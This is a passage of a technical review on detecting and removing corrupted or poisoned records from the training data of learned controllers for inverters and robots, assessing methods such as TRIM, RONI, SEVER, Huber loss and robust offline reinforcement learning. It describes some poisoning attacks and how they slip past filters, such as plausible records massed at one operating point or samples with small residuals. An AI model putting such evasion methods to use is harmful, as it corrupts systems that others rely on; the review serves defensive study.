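The second step is meant to show how strongly each input affects the prediction. Sahoo and colleagues multiply the network's mean squared error by a probability for input i, and call the product K_i the "node risk probability". From these products they calculate a partial weight b_i for each input, which they then scale so that the weights add up to 1:

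b_i = (1/n) · (K_i − Σ K_j), where the sum covers all the other inputs

c_i = b_i / Σ b_i

They suggest that an engineer who is looking for critical deviations should follow up the input with the highest weight c_i.

If there are more than two inputs, these formulas reverse the ranking. Suppose the first of six inputs accounts for half of the total K and the other five for a tenth each. The first then has b = 0, and each of the others has a negative b. The sum of the b values is also negative, so dividing by it gives each of the five minor inputs a positive weight of 0.2. The input with by far the largest K gets a weight of zero, so anyone following the advice would examine only the other five.

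The formulas may contain a misprint and differ from what was computed. Either way, the mistake does not affect which samples are removed, because the removal rule does not use the weights.

### The removal rule

For the third step, Sahoo and colleagues split the inputs of the network into an altered part x_p and the remaining part x_c. They assume that the two parts do not interact, so that the output is a sum:

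h(x) = h(x_p, x_c) = g(x_c) + h(x_p)

The preprint then gives the derivative ∂h/∂x_p as h′(x_c). It should be h′(x_p), because g(x_c) does not change when x_p does. The intended conclusion is that the response to x_c has the same shape whatever the value of x_p. If an engineer plots one curve per record, n − 1 of them should follow a common pattern, and the altered record's curve should lie above or below them, which identifies it as the record to remove.

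The claim about the common shape is correct, but the claim about the outlier does not follow. Goldstein and colleagues start from almost the same equation and conclude that every curve is shifted by an amount that depends on the record's other inputs. They treat parallel curves at different heights as normal for an additive model. A shift would identify a bad record only if the other inputs were the same in every record, and such a training set would be useless for a controller.

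For example, two genuine records from the inverter may differ only because the operator asked for more reactive power in one of them. If i_q is zero in one record and 20 A in the other, their v_d curves lie 0.05 apart, which is about as far as the largest alteration of v_d can move m_d.

A worse problem with the v_d plot is that, for a given network, altering a record's v_d does not change its curve at all. The calculation replaces the recorded voltage with each value on the horizontal axis in turn, so the false value has no effect.

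The alteration does shift the record's curves for the other inputs. In a plot against i_d, for example, v_d is held at its recorded value, so the false voltage shifts the curve up or down by as much as 0.054. But the curve for a genuine record from a 50% sag is shifted by 0.54 in the same plot. An engineer who removes the records with the most displaced curves first will therefore discard the entire sag before reaching any altered sample.

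A more useful clue is the distance between a record and its own v_d curve. In a falsified record, m_d was right for the true voltage, so it lies as much as 0.054 off the curve when plotted at the false voltage. The records from the sag lie on their curves, provided the network has learned the control law. This distance is the network's prediction error for the record, so an engineer can calculate it without drawing any curves. It plays the same role as the residual from the control law, but uses the network's prediction instead of the formula's.

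The distance should be measured from the record's own curve, not from the red average, because the other inputs also scatter genuine points above and below the average, by 0.05 in the example with 20 A of reactive current. *The Energy Paradox of AI in Power Electronics*, a white paper Sahoo co-wrote for the IEEE Power Electronics Society (PELS), recommends explainable AI that covers data quality as well as predictions, but notes the general difficulty that inputs in this field depend on one another through cross-coupling.

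### Removing the altered samples

In their second test, Sahoo and colleagues applied the rule to the 5,000 altered voltages. They found no outliers for the network trained on clean data. The network trained on altered data gave a nearly constant m_d for voltages between 0.4 and 0.8 p.u. A few of its individual curves ran close to the modulation limits, where the inverter may clip its output, and some points lay above 1 p.u. They identified the outliers by inspecting the scatter plots, removed them, and retrained the network.

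The flat stretch is hard to explain. Alterations of at most 0.05 cannot move a sample from 1 p.u. into the range between 0.4 and 0.8. If the training set contained no sags, the network would have learned little response to voltage, but then the clean network's response should have been flat too. If it did contain sags, those samples should have outweighed the random alterations and kept the response close to the correct slope. The flat line looks much like the one from the first test, where the cause was missing data, which deleting samples would not fix.

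Sahoo and colleagues attribute the points above 1 p.u. to the alterations. This is reasonable if the voltage in their simulation never exceeds nominal, but a real overvoltage would look the same. Grid voltage often rises slightly above nominal, and the normal band that Haider and colleagues use extends to 1.05 p.u., which is also the highest value an alteration can produce from a sample at 1 p.u. Deleting everything above 1 p.u. would therefore remove a lot of normal operating data on a real grid. It would also miss about half of the altered samples, because the random shifts lower the voltage as often as they raise it.

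Sahoo and colleagues report few results after cleaning. They planted the 5,000 altered samples themselves, so they could have counted how many their rule found, but they do not give that number. They also do not say how many samples the rule removed in total, or how many of those were genuine. Their evidence that cleaning worked is a plot of the retrained controller's performance, with no fit score and no value for the imbalance between the phases. They describe a single simulated run.

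The rule also has no numerical threshold, so two engineers looking at the same plot could delete different samples. Sahoo and colleagues do not compare it with a simpler filter. In steady operation, the rate-of-change limit described earlier would catch about four fifths of these alterations without a trained network. They list a smaller training set among the advantages of their method, but they do not report a count of false removals, so readers cannot tell whether the controller needed the samples that were removed.

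### What later work did with the idea

No later publication seems to have repeated the removal experiment or measured how often the rule is right. The closest thing to a review is in *A Robust and Explainable Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach For Power Electronics* (2022), by Beattie, Mulinka and colleagues, including Sahoo. They describe the 2021 method as useful for removing adversarial data outside the range of accepted values, but say it does not detect "data overloading", where too many samples fall in one part of the plot. An attacker could exploit this by adding thousands of individually plausible records at one operating point.

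Beattie and colleagues use other methods to detect faults in a running converter. Their main method, the Matrix Profile, compares each short stretch of a signal with all the others and flags a stretch if even its closest match is very different. On the converter's frequency signal, it detected all four test faults without a false alarm. A second detector based on a neural network also found all four, but only 63% of the samples it flagged for a three-phase grid fault belonged to the fault.

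One of the four faults was a voltage sag. An operator wants an alarm when the voltage sags in a running converter, but the same detector applied to training data would mark records for deletion that the inverter's controller needs.

Sahoo and Blaabjerg (2023), in *Data-Driven Controllability of Power Electronics Under Boundary Conditions*, moved from cleaning data to building the physics into the training. They did so because records from real systems seldom include rare events, a point for which they cite the 2021 study. Training penalizes the network for prediction errors, as usual, and also for predicted currents that violate the circuit equations. Other penalties keep it within the operating limits and tie it to the correct initial state.

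Sahoo and Blaabjerg tested this on a 10 kVA laboratory inverter, which the 2021 study had not done. The physics-informed network needed 3,000 samples and reached an average accuracy of 98.76%. An ordinary network trained on 3,000,001 samples became unstable when the active-power reference rose from 0.6 to 0.65 p.u. When they cut its data to about 2.5 million samples, the inverter lost synchrony with the grid. They also propose a rule for which records to save, based on how close voltage and reactive power are to their limits. The rule is meant to collect data from the extremes, which the visual outlier rule could easily throw away.

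Some newer work checks the controller with a bound in place of an average curve. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Explainability for Power Electronics*, ask how far a network's output can move when its inputs move a little. They look for a constant L such that

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂. A small L guarantees that minor sensor noise cannot cause a violent reaction. They prove such a bound for a network built from a converter's circuit equations and confirm it in simulation. An average curve gives no comparable guarantee, because a violent reaction in a few records hardly moves it. But the bound would not expose the inverter network that had never seen a sag. An output that ignores v_d completely satisfies the inequality for v_d with L = 0.

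Claes and colleagues turn the response curve into part of the training and delete nothing. They minimise

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (distance between the network's curve and the known shape)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the known shape counts. For the inverter, the known shape would be the straight line with slope 2/V_dc. The designer can enforce it at evenly spaced voltages, including voltages for which there are no records.

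On a standard artificial test problem with 50 to 300 training samples, the constraint improved the predictions and the curves at every sample size. Claes and colleagues then removed all training samples in which one input exceeded 0.75, leaving a gap similar to the missing low voltages in the first inverter data set. The constrained networks lost less accuracy in the missing range than an unconstrained one. They also tested the constraint with wrong prior knowledge, but not with corrupted records. Because the constraint applies to the average curve, a network can satisfy it even when its individual responses are wrong in opposite directions.

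## Filters based on the trained model's errors

Several filters from statistics and computer security use the residual between a recorded action and the network's prediction. This residual is also the most useful clue in the response curves. Researchers developed these filters mostly for ordinary prediction rather than control. All of them have to account for the model having learned from the bad samples too. If those samples distort the fit enough, they can have small residuals while good samples have large ones.

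### Discarding the worst fits and refitting

In 2018, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, introduced a filter called TRIM for linear regression. It assumes that a training set of N samples contains n genuine ones and p bad ones, and it looks for the model and the n samples that fit each other best:

minimise L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where I picks out n of the N samples

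Here θ holds the model's weights, D_I is the chosen set of samples, and L is the mean squared error, plus a penalty on large weights in some models. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM starts by fitting the model to n samples picked at random. It then calculates the residuals of all N samples, refits the model to the n samples with the smallest residuals, and repeats these two steps until the loss stops changing.

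Five samples are enough to see this work. Suppose a controller follows the rule u = −2x, where x is the measured error and u the action. For x = 1 to 5, the correct actions are −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10, but the log gives the last one as +2. The best line through the origin for all five samples has the slope

Σxu / Σx² = (−2 − 8 − 18 − 32 + 10) / 55 = −50/55 ≈ −0.91

The first four samples have residuals of −1.1, −2.2, −3.3 and −4.4, and the fifth has +6.5. Discarding the fifth and refitting gives −60/30 = −2, which is the correct rule.

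This calculation started from all five samples, but TRIM starts from a random four, and one of the five possible starts leads to the wrong result. If the first fit leaves out x = 4, its slope is −18/39, or about −0.46. The fourth sample then has a residual of −6.2 and the fifth only 4.3, so TRIM keeps the false fifth sample and permanently discards the good fourth one. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, but not that it finds the best answer. Here an engineer could run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest loss.

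Extra starts do not help if the fifth sample is genuine. Suppose an emergency rule at the plant reverses the action at x = 5. The log contains the same five pairs of numbers, so the same steps delete the fifth sample and return a slope of −2 with a perfect fit. A controller trained on the remaining samples will output −10 in an emergency that requires +2. A longer log would not help either if p is large enough to cover all the emergency samples.

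A more flexible model could fit the reversal, and the filter would then keep the sample, but the same model could also fit a false value. The filter is less likely to remove samples from the inverter's sags than from this emergency, because a network that has learned the control law fits most of the sag samples well. It fits them less well just after a sag begins or ends, when the accumulated error, which the network does not receive as an input, is changing.

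TRIM comes with a guarantee for the best solution of its objective, which the procedure may or may not find. With α = p/n,

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · L(D_tr, θ*)

where θ̂ is that solution, D_tr is the genuine data and θ* is the model trained on the genuine data alone. If α is 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1.25. The bound holds however the attacker chose the bad samples, but D′ is only some subset of (1 − α)·n genuine samples. It leaves out p genuine samples, and nothing in the theorem determines which. For the inverter with its 5,000 altered records, the guarantee could exclude 5,000 good ones, or half of a sag lasting a tenth of a second.

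In their 2018 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned data on drug doses, loans and house prices at rates of 4% to 20%. Their strongest attack raised the prediction error by a factor of up to 155.7. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. But they gave TRIM the correct number of poisoned samples, which the owner of a suspect archive doesn't know.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested how TRIM performs when the assumed poisoning rate is wrong. They planted 4% poison and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10%. Rates that were too low left poison in the data, and rates that were too high removed good samples. Both increased the error on new data. The usual remedy is to test several rates on held-out data, but data held out from a poisoned archive may also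 contain poison.

iTrim, a variant of TRIM, runs TRIM with increasing assumed poisoning rates and measures the training error on the remaining samples each time. This error falls steeply while TRIM is removing poison, then levels off, and iTrim uses the rate at which the levelling off begins. On records of the blood thinner warfarin, 2% poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim reduced it to 8.51. iTrim also outperformed TRIM on average over 26 data sets when both had to allow for up to 14% poison.

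The bend was sharp because the attack moved each target to the opposite end of its range. The inverter's alterations would probably not produce such a bend. If their sizes are spread evenly from zero upwards, the training error falls gradually as TRIM removes them, with no obvious place to stop.

Discarding the worst-fitting samples can lower accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) discarded such samples from a training set of 40,556 photographs of house numbers that contained no planted corruption. Removing 3% of the images lowered accuracy from 94.26% to 93.68%, and removing 30% lowered it to 89.41%. The smaller training set may explain some of the larger drop.

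### Testing samples against trusted data

A small set of records known to be correct is a better basis for filtering than the model's own errors. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), originally a defence for spam filters, trains the model with and without a given sample and compares the two versions on a separate validation set. It rejects the sample if including it makes the predictions much worse. The engineer has to supply the validation set and decide how much worse the predictions must be for a sample to be rejected.

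In the five-sample example, if the trusted set contains only the correct pair x = 3, u = −6, including the suspect fifth sample produces an error of 3.3 on this pair and leaving it out produces none, so RONI rejects it. If the reversal is genuine and the trusted set also contains x = 5, u = +2, the sum of squared errors is 54 with the fifth sample and 144 without it, so RONI keeps it. TRIM cannot make this distinction. But RONI can keep samples of a rare condition only if the trusted set already contains a verified example of it.

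RONI does not scale well. Jagielski and colleagues point out that it worked on spam because a single email containing every word in the dictionary can do visible damage. In regression, each bad sample usually has a small effect. In their tests, which used a validation set of 50 samples, RONI raised the error of one type of linear model by 18% compared with no defence. For the inverter, testing every sample would require about 700,000 additional training runs, and one altered voltage would probably change the network less than a different set of random starting weights would.

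Influence estimates avoid the retraining. As Liu and colleagues explain, influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how much an estimate depends on a single data point. If a model minimises the sum of its samples' losses f_i, leaving out sample i shifts its weights by approximately

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹ · ∇f_i(θ)

The gradient ∇f_i measures how the sample's loss changes with the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. In the five-sample example, if each loss is half the squared residual, H is Σx² = 55 and the gradient of the fifth sample is −32.7, so the estimated shift from removing it is −0.60. This gives a slope of −1.50 without the sample, but the true value is −2. The estimate is inaccurate because the fifth sample contributes almost half of H. It still correctly ranks that sample first, since the estimated shifts for the others are at most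 0.32.

A sample can have a large influence on the model without being corrupted. To tell whether that influence is harmful, the engineer has to calculate how it changes predictions on trusted data, so this method needs a clean test set, as RONI does. Without one, deleting the most influential samples is risky, because the model's predictions for a rare condition may depend heavily on each of its few records.

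### Looking for a shared pull

An attacker who controls many samples can make each one look ordinary. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on linear regression, in which the bad samples together force all the weights towards zero. The bad samples' residuals fell well within the range of the good samples' residuals, so filters that removed the samples with the largest errors deleted mostly good data. Most of the filters tested left the model worse than no filter did.

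Their alternative, SEVER, uses the gradients instead of the residuals. To move a model a long way, bad samples have to pull its weights strongly along a common direction. SEVER fits the model, calculates the gradient for each sample and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction v along which the gradients vary most, known as the top singular vector, and gives each sample the score

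τ_i = ((∇f_i(w) − average gradient) · v)²

where w holds the fitted weights. It removes samples with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats. This is affordable for the inverter's small network, which has 92 adjustable weights if it includes the usual offsets.

The five-sample model has only one weight, so there is only one direction. The gradients are 1.1, 4.4, 9.8, 17.5 and −32.7. The fifth sample's score, which is its squared gradient, is 3.5 times the next highest, while its squared residual is 2.25 times the next highest. The gap is wider for gradients because the gradient in this model is the residual multiplied by the input, so if two samples have equal errors, the one with the more extreme input gets the higher score. This is a drawback for a controller whose rare operating conditions lie at the extremes.

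The theoretical version of SEVER assumes a limit on how much the gradients of good samples vary, and it stops filtering when the variation is small enough. Its error then grows with the square root of the contaminated fraction ε, but not with the number of weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version in their regression experiments, removing a fraction ε/2 of the samples in each of four rounds. This deleted about twice as many samples as they had planted, so about half of the deleted samples were genuine even if the filter caught every bad one.

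SEVER still gave good results in the reported experiments. On drug-discovery data with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods. The error on uncorrupted data was 1.23. On an email data set with 1% corruption, SEVER misclassified at most 7.3% of messages, while the other methods misclassified 13.4% to 20.5%.

With 3% corruption, however, six of the 48 email attacks got through two rounds of filtering, and the worst raised the error to 13.5%. Some of the bad emails had no gradient until the filter removed others and the model changed. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less in all six cases.

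### Down-weighting instead of deleting

A robust loss keeps every sample but limits how hard a badly fitting one can pull. The most common is the Huber loss, which for a residual r is

r² / (2δ) if |r| ≤ δ

|r| − δ/2 if |r| > δ

With squared loss, a sample's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its residual, whereas with the Huber loss it stops growing once the residual reaches δ. The engineer must choose δ but does not need to know how many samples are bad.

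With δ = 1, the Huber fit to the five samples has a slope of −1.83, compared with −0.91 for least squares. The fifth sample has about 9% of the influence it would have under a squared loss with the same scale. If that sample is a genuine emergency, down-weighting barely helps the controller, which outputs −9.2 at x = 5 instead of +2. But the sample stays in the file, so the engineer can restore its weight later.

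Early tests of the Huber loss seem to contradict one another. In the warfarin experiment by Müller and colleagues, the same 2% poison raised the error of Huber regression only from 8.40 to 8.46. But Jagielski and colleagues found that on house prices, Huber regression made the error 3.28 times larger than it was with no defence.

The difference is probably due to the attacks. Müller and colleagues change only a sample's target, moving it to the far end of the range, which produces a large residual that the loss limits. Jagielski and colleagues choose inputs and targets together so that the poisoned samples resemble genuine data, and limiting large residuals does nothing about bad samples whose residuals are small.

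### Reinforcement learning from corrupted logs

The tests closest to control come from reinforcement learning on recorded data, and they use much heavier corruption than the 0.7% in the inverter study. The controllers mostly run simulated robots rather than plants. Most of the methods limit the effect of bad records during training instead of deleting them.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) is the starting point for the recent work. Yang and colleagues added random noise, on a scale of one standard deviation, to 30% of the transitions in a log, corrupting the states, actions, rewards or next states in separate tests. Two of the leading algorithms, EDAC and MSG, lost much of their performance. Plain imitation of the logged actions lost only 0.4% on average, but it started from a lower level because it copies poor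 decisions along with good ones.

The algorithm implicit Q-learning (IQL) was a useful compromise. It estimates Q, the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, and V, a typical value for the state. It then imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β·(Q − V)) so that actions with better expected results count for more. The constant β sets how much more. IQL worked fairly well with false states, actions and rewards, but not with false next states.

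A false next state s′ is particularly harmful because IQL learns Q from the target r + γ·V(s′), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. One wrong s′ can make this target far too high or too low. The robust version, RIQL, therefore uses the Huber loss when learning Q. It also trains several Q networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates. Where the networks disagree, as they tend to do on corrupted records, this lowers the estimate of Q, which in turn lowers the weight of the logged action. RIQL also rescales all states to a common range.

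Networks may also disagree about genuine situations that they have rarely seen, so this weighting can suppress rare conditions too. The theory contains a similar warning. Yang and colleagues prove that for IQL, the part of the performance loss caused by corruption is at most

(2·R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(M·ζ / N)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, ζ the total amount of corruption and N the number of samples. M measures how much more often the controller will meet a situation than the data contain it. If sags are a hundred times rarer in the log than in service, M is at least 100, and the bound is ten times weaker than it would be for perfectly matched data.

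*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) compares IQL and RIQL again on three simulated walking and hopping robots. Xu and Chen corrupted 30% of the data, either at random or with changes calculated to do harm. They altered only the states in half the tests, and altered states, actions and rewards in independently chosen subsets in the rest. If each subset covers 30% of the data, about two thirds of the transitions in those latter tests contain at least one false value.

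They also tried both algorithms with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low after small changes. In the average scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

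| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| IQL with SAM | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| RIQL with SAM | 39.5 | 40.1 |

RIQL was clearly better than IQL against the calculated changes but no better against random ones. SAM helped IQL in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption but made RIQL worse in 4 of the 12. Xu and Chen therefore overstate the result when they call the improvement consistent. They ran each test with only three random seeds and chose the size of SAM's step separately for each robot. The scores are also low in absolute terms, and without results on clean data for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the corruption reduced performance.

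Other successors estimate which records are corrupted. As Xu and Chen describe them, UWMSG gives less weight to transitions that several networks disagree on, and TRACER looks for transitions that contradict a learned model of the dynamics. ADG tries to reconstruct the clean data before training. Xu and Chen object that corrupted data may not always show up as uncertainty or inconsistency.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests even heavier corruption, replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in a log with random ones. On a task that involves moving a cube, its method, DriftQL, was the best of those compared at every level. On a maze task, an algorithm called ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL overtook it only at 40%. The actions are replaced during data collection. If the simulated robots carried out the random actions, the records accurately describe poor behaviour and are not corrupted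 in the sense used here, so a filter that searched for false records would find none.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies controllers that, like the hotel system's, keep learning after deployment. It corrupts both the original log and the transitions the controller collects later.

### Learning a system's dynamics from corrupted records

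When an engineer fits a model of a plant to a trajectory, one false reading corrupts two time steps, as in the hotel system's transitions. Suppose a disturbance halves at every step, so that x_{k+1} = a·x_k with a = 0.5, and the true readings are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the logger writes 0 in place of 2, two of the four pairs of successive readings, 4 → 0 and 0 → 1, are wrong. Least squares then estimates a as 0.40, so the disturbance appears to die away faster than it does.

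Minimising the sum of absolute errors, known as an L1 fit, recovers 0.5 exactly. Like the Huber loss, it limits the influence of a large residual, but not that of a large false input. If the logger writes −6 instead of 0, the L1 estimate is −0.17, which has the wrong sign.

*Sparsity-exploiting Gaussian Process for Robust Transient Learning of Power System Dynamics* (Gao, Li and Pileggi, 2026) applies the L1 idea to a much larger system. Its method estimates how the speeds of a grid's generators swing after a disturbance. Only some generators have phasor measurement units, meters that take precisely timed readings. The method predicts the speeds of the others but does not control anything.

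It first calculates how strongly the readings of each pair of meters vary together. With m meters, this gives an m × m matrix C, and a bad meter spoils only its own row and column. Gao and colleagues then fit a matrix Σ(A), whose adjustable parameters A work through the physical equations of the generators, by minimising

‖Σ(A) − C‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two matrices. This allows a few rows and columns to disagree badly without dragging the rest of the fit towards them. A least-squares fit spreads the damage over almost the whole matrix.

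The second step identifies the bad meters. Each meter i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and a mask M removes the rows and columns of meters whose weight is 1. The method chooses the weights that minimise

‖(Σ(A) − C) ⊙ M‖₁ + β·Σ w_i

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Flagging a meter removes its errors from the first term but costs β in the second, so the method flags it only if its errors are large enough. It then discards all data from meters with weights above 0.5. The engineer does not have to specify how many meters are bad but does have to choose β, and the right value depends on the system. Gao and colleagues used 0.8 on a grid with 30 connection points, or buses, 6 or 17 on one with 300 buses, and 50 on one with 1,354.

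The 1,354-bus grid has 260 generators, 99 of which had meters in this test. Gao and colleagues falsified the data from 10 of those meters, which affected about 19% of the entries in the matrix. They plotted predictions for three unmetered generators representing the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the errors, which were 1.5%, 2.5% and 4.1% of the range over which the speed varied. Grouping generators that move together cut the prediction time from 9,895 seconds to 545, and treating each group as a single machine cut it to 24.

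All the data are synthetic, and for the largest grid there is no comparison with an ordinary least-squares fit. The benefit of the robust method is clearer on the 300-bus grid, where it reduced the error caused by false data from 15.1% to 4.6% for one plotted generator. When the clocks of 5 of the 22 meters ran at the wrong speed, it reduced the error less, from 5.2% to 3.2%.

The method assumes that a meter is bad if its readings do not vary with the others as the fitted model predicts. A good meter at a generator near a local fault could show the same pattern. The filter would then discard every reading from that meter, including those that record how the generator responded to the fault.

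## What removal does to accuracy, control performance and interpretability

Retraining a controller on filtered data can change how closely it fits recorded actions, how well it runs the plant, and how easily people understand it. These three effects can move in opposite directions, though studies of data cleaning often report them as one. If a filter deletes every voltage sag from an inverter's records, the retrained network may fit the remaining records more closely and have a simpler response curve, but the current will surge at the next sag.

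*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews similar conflicts across machine learning. For example, training a classifier to resist manipulated inputs tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary ones and widens the gap between the classes it handles well and those it handles badly.

### Accuracy depends on the test set

Suppose the engineer filters the inverter's records before splitting them into training and test sets. If the filter deletes sags, neither set contains any. A network trained on all the data might have a root-mean-square error in m_d of 0.005 in normal operation and 0.02 in a 50% sag. The network trained on filtered data might have an error of 0.002 in normal operation but 0.54 in the same sag, because its m_d doesn't change when the voltage drops.

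On the filtered test set, the second network has an error 0.002 to 0.005 lower than the first network's. If 1% of the original records come from sags, the second network's error on an unfiltered test set is 0.054, about ten times the first network's.

Filtering the test set improves a network's score even when the network has not changed. Filters such as TRIM delete the samples with the largest residuals, which makes the test easier.

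The engineer should therefore set aside the test data before cleaning, and neither filter it nor use it to choose the filter's thresholds. The test set should consist of whole recordings rather than randomly chosen samples. The inverter's samples are only 10 microseconds apart, so a random split puts nearly identical samples in the training and test sets, and the test then mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training data.

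A test set fixed early can still contain incorrect records. If someone has altered a test record's v_d, even the output of a network that follows the control law perfectly will differ from the recorded m_d. Engineers therefore need to check test records against independent evidence, such as a second sensor or the grid operator's fault log. They can also generate test cases in a simulator, where the true values are known.

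Results should be reported separately for each operating condition. If only one record in 10,000 comes from a sag, the two networks above have overall errors of 0.005 and 0.006, a difference too small to reveal that one of them is dangerous.

### What an image filter threw away

Ponzio, Macii and colleagues (2021), in *W2WNet*, directly measured the downside of cleaning training data, although they worked with images. They classified each training image 100 times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and calculated an uncertainty score from the results. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the images into two groups by uncertainty, and discarded the less certain group before training the final classifier.

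In one test of a filter for removing bad images, letters were added to a set of handwritten digits, and photographs with wrong labels, blurring, cropping or changed scale were added to a set of small photographs. The added images amounted to 10%, 20% or 30% of the original set. Because the bad images were known, it was possible to count both those the filter missed and the good images it wrongly removed. The filter caught between 30% and 70% of the bad images. It removed almost no genuine digits from the corrupted sets, but in the worst case, with the most heavily corrupted photographs, it removed 17% of the useful images. It also removed about 5% of the digits and 10% of the photographs when no bad images had been added.

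Accuracy on the corrupted sets was still 5 to 10% higher than that of an ordinary network of the same design, so average accuracy can evidently rise even when a filter discards a sixth of the useful data. Ponzio and colleagues argue that removing images from the original sets did no harm because those images were so ambiguous that people could hardly classify them either. This is plausible for photographs with thousands of examples per class. It is less plausible for a sag, because its records can be clear and still be the only ones of their kind.

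The system also flags uncertain images when it is in use. This helps, but an accuracy score that counted only the accepted images would rise each time the system rejected a hard one. An inverter cannot reject hard inputs, because it has to output a value of m_d at every instant, including during a voltage sag.

### How small errors grow in a running plant

When a controller in a running plant takes a wrong action, it changes the next measurement and then has to respond to that change, whereas a prediction error on recorded data doesn't affect later samples.

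For example, take a plant whose deviation x from the desired value follows

x_{k+1} = 1.2·x_k + u_k

Without control, the deviation grows by 20% at every step. Under the correct rule, u = −0.3x, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9, so disturbances shrink. If a learned controller uses u = −0.15x, the factor is 1.05 and they grow. For a recorded deviation of 0.01, the two rules' outputs differ by only 0.0015, but after 100 steps under the learned controller the deviation is about 130 times larger. Records from a well-controlled plant contain mostly small deviations, so the mistake barely affects the fit score.

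Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use a bound that describes this accumulation for imitators:

D(ρ_θ ‖ ρ_E) ≤ (1/T) · Σ (T − t) · E[D(π_θ ‖ π_E)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The left side compares the states that the learned controller and the expert visit over T steps, and the right side compares the actions they choose at each step t. The factor T − t is the number of steps remaining, so in a run of 100 steps, an error at step 1 counts 99 times as much as the same error at step 99. The average E is over states the learned controller reaches, whereas training measures errors in states the expert reached. If removal has left some states without training examples, a small early error can lead the controller into them.

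Ordinary sensor noise can cause the first error. Li and colleagues warn that such noise can lead to oscillation, overshoot or instability in a converter.

Only tests with the controller running reveal these effects. Stability is the first thing to check. Overshoot is how far currents and voltages go past their targets before they settle. If the operator raises the current reference from 10 to 20 A and the current peaks at 21.5 A, the overshoot is 15% of the step. Constraint violations are measured by how often, how far and for how long a quantity exceeds a safety limit, such as the inverter's maximum current.

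Voltage unbalance measures how much the voltages of the three phases differ. One simple version divides the largest deviation from their average by that average, so phases of 330, 327 and 321 V have an unbalance of 1.5%. Such a measure can identify a network like the one that left the inverter's phases unbalanced despite a fit score of 0.9999.

A comparison should test every controller on the same scripted disturbances, including voltage sags of several depths and durations. The worst result matters as well as the average, because a single excessive current trips a protection relay.

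### Robots retrained on filtered data

Few studies have removed samples from a controller's training data, retrained the controller and measured how well it performed. Sahoo and colleagues' single simulated run is one of the few examples for infrastructure. More evidence comes from robotics, mostly from robot arms that learn to handle objects by imitating people. In most of those tests every demonstration completed its task, so the filters were mainly removing clumsy or unhelpful examples rather than false records.

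Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extend the influence functions described earlier from prediction error to closed-loop success. They first run the trained robot and give each run τ a score R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a demonstration ξ is then

Ψ(ξ) = average over runs of (R(τ) / H) · ΣΣ Ψ_a

where H is the length of a run and Ψ_a estimates how much one recorded action in ξ raised the likelihood of one action in the run. The sums cover all pairs of such actions. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in successful runs get high values, and those that encouraged the actions in failed runs get low ones. The filter removes the demonstrations with the lowest values.

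One test on a real robot arm resembles the problem of the missing sag. In 80 demonstrations, the operator slid a box under a shelf, and in 40 they picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The robot trained on nearly all the demonstrations always slid the box and failed every time. When trained on data curated with CUPID, it succeeded in 84 to 88% of runs. Robots trained on data selected by two filters for high-quality demonstrations still slid the box, because the filters rated the more varied pick-and-place movements as lower quality.

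In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the data contained a misleading link between the background colour and the right way to pull. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. On a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, it improved success by 38% on average. Each controller was run 25 times, which is enough to trust differences this large between two particular controllers, but not to show how much the results would vary if both were trained again.

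In simulations averaged over three random seeds, Agia and colleagues found that the benefit of removing demonstrations depended on the task. For a two-armed transport task, curation with an added quality score beat a published result using fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations. For lifting a cube, 15% of the data was enough. For placing a nut on a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse. Even using the true quality labels to remove the worst demonstrations first reduced performance on two of the three tasks. Agia and colleagues also tried choosing demonstrations by the controller's prediction loss, but left this method out of the main comparison because it did relatively poorly.

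Hejna and colleagues approach the problem without running the robot. Their filter, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

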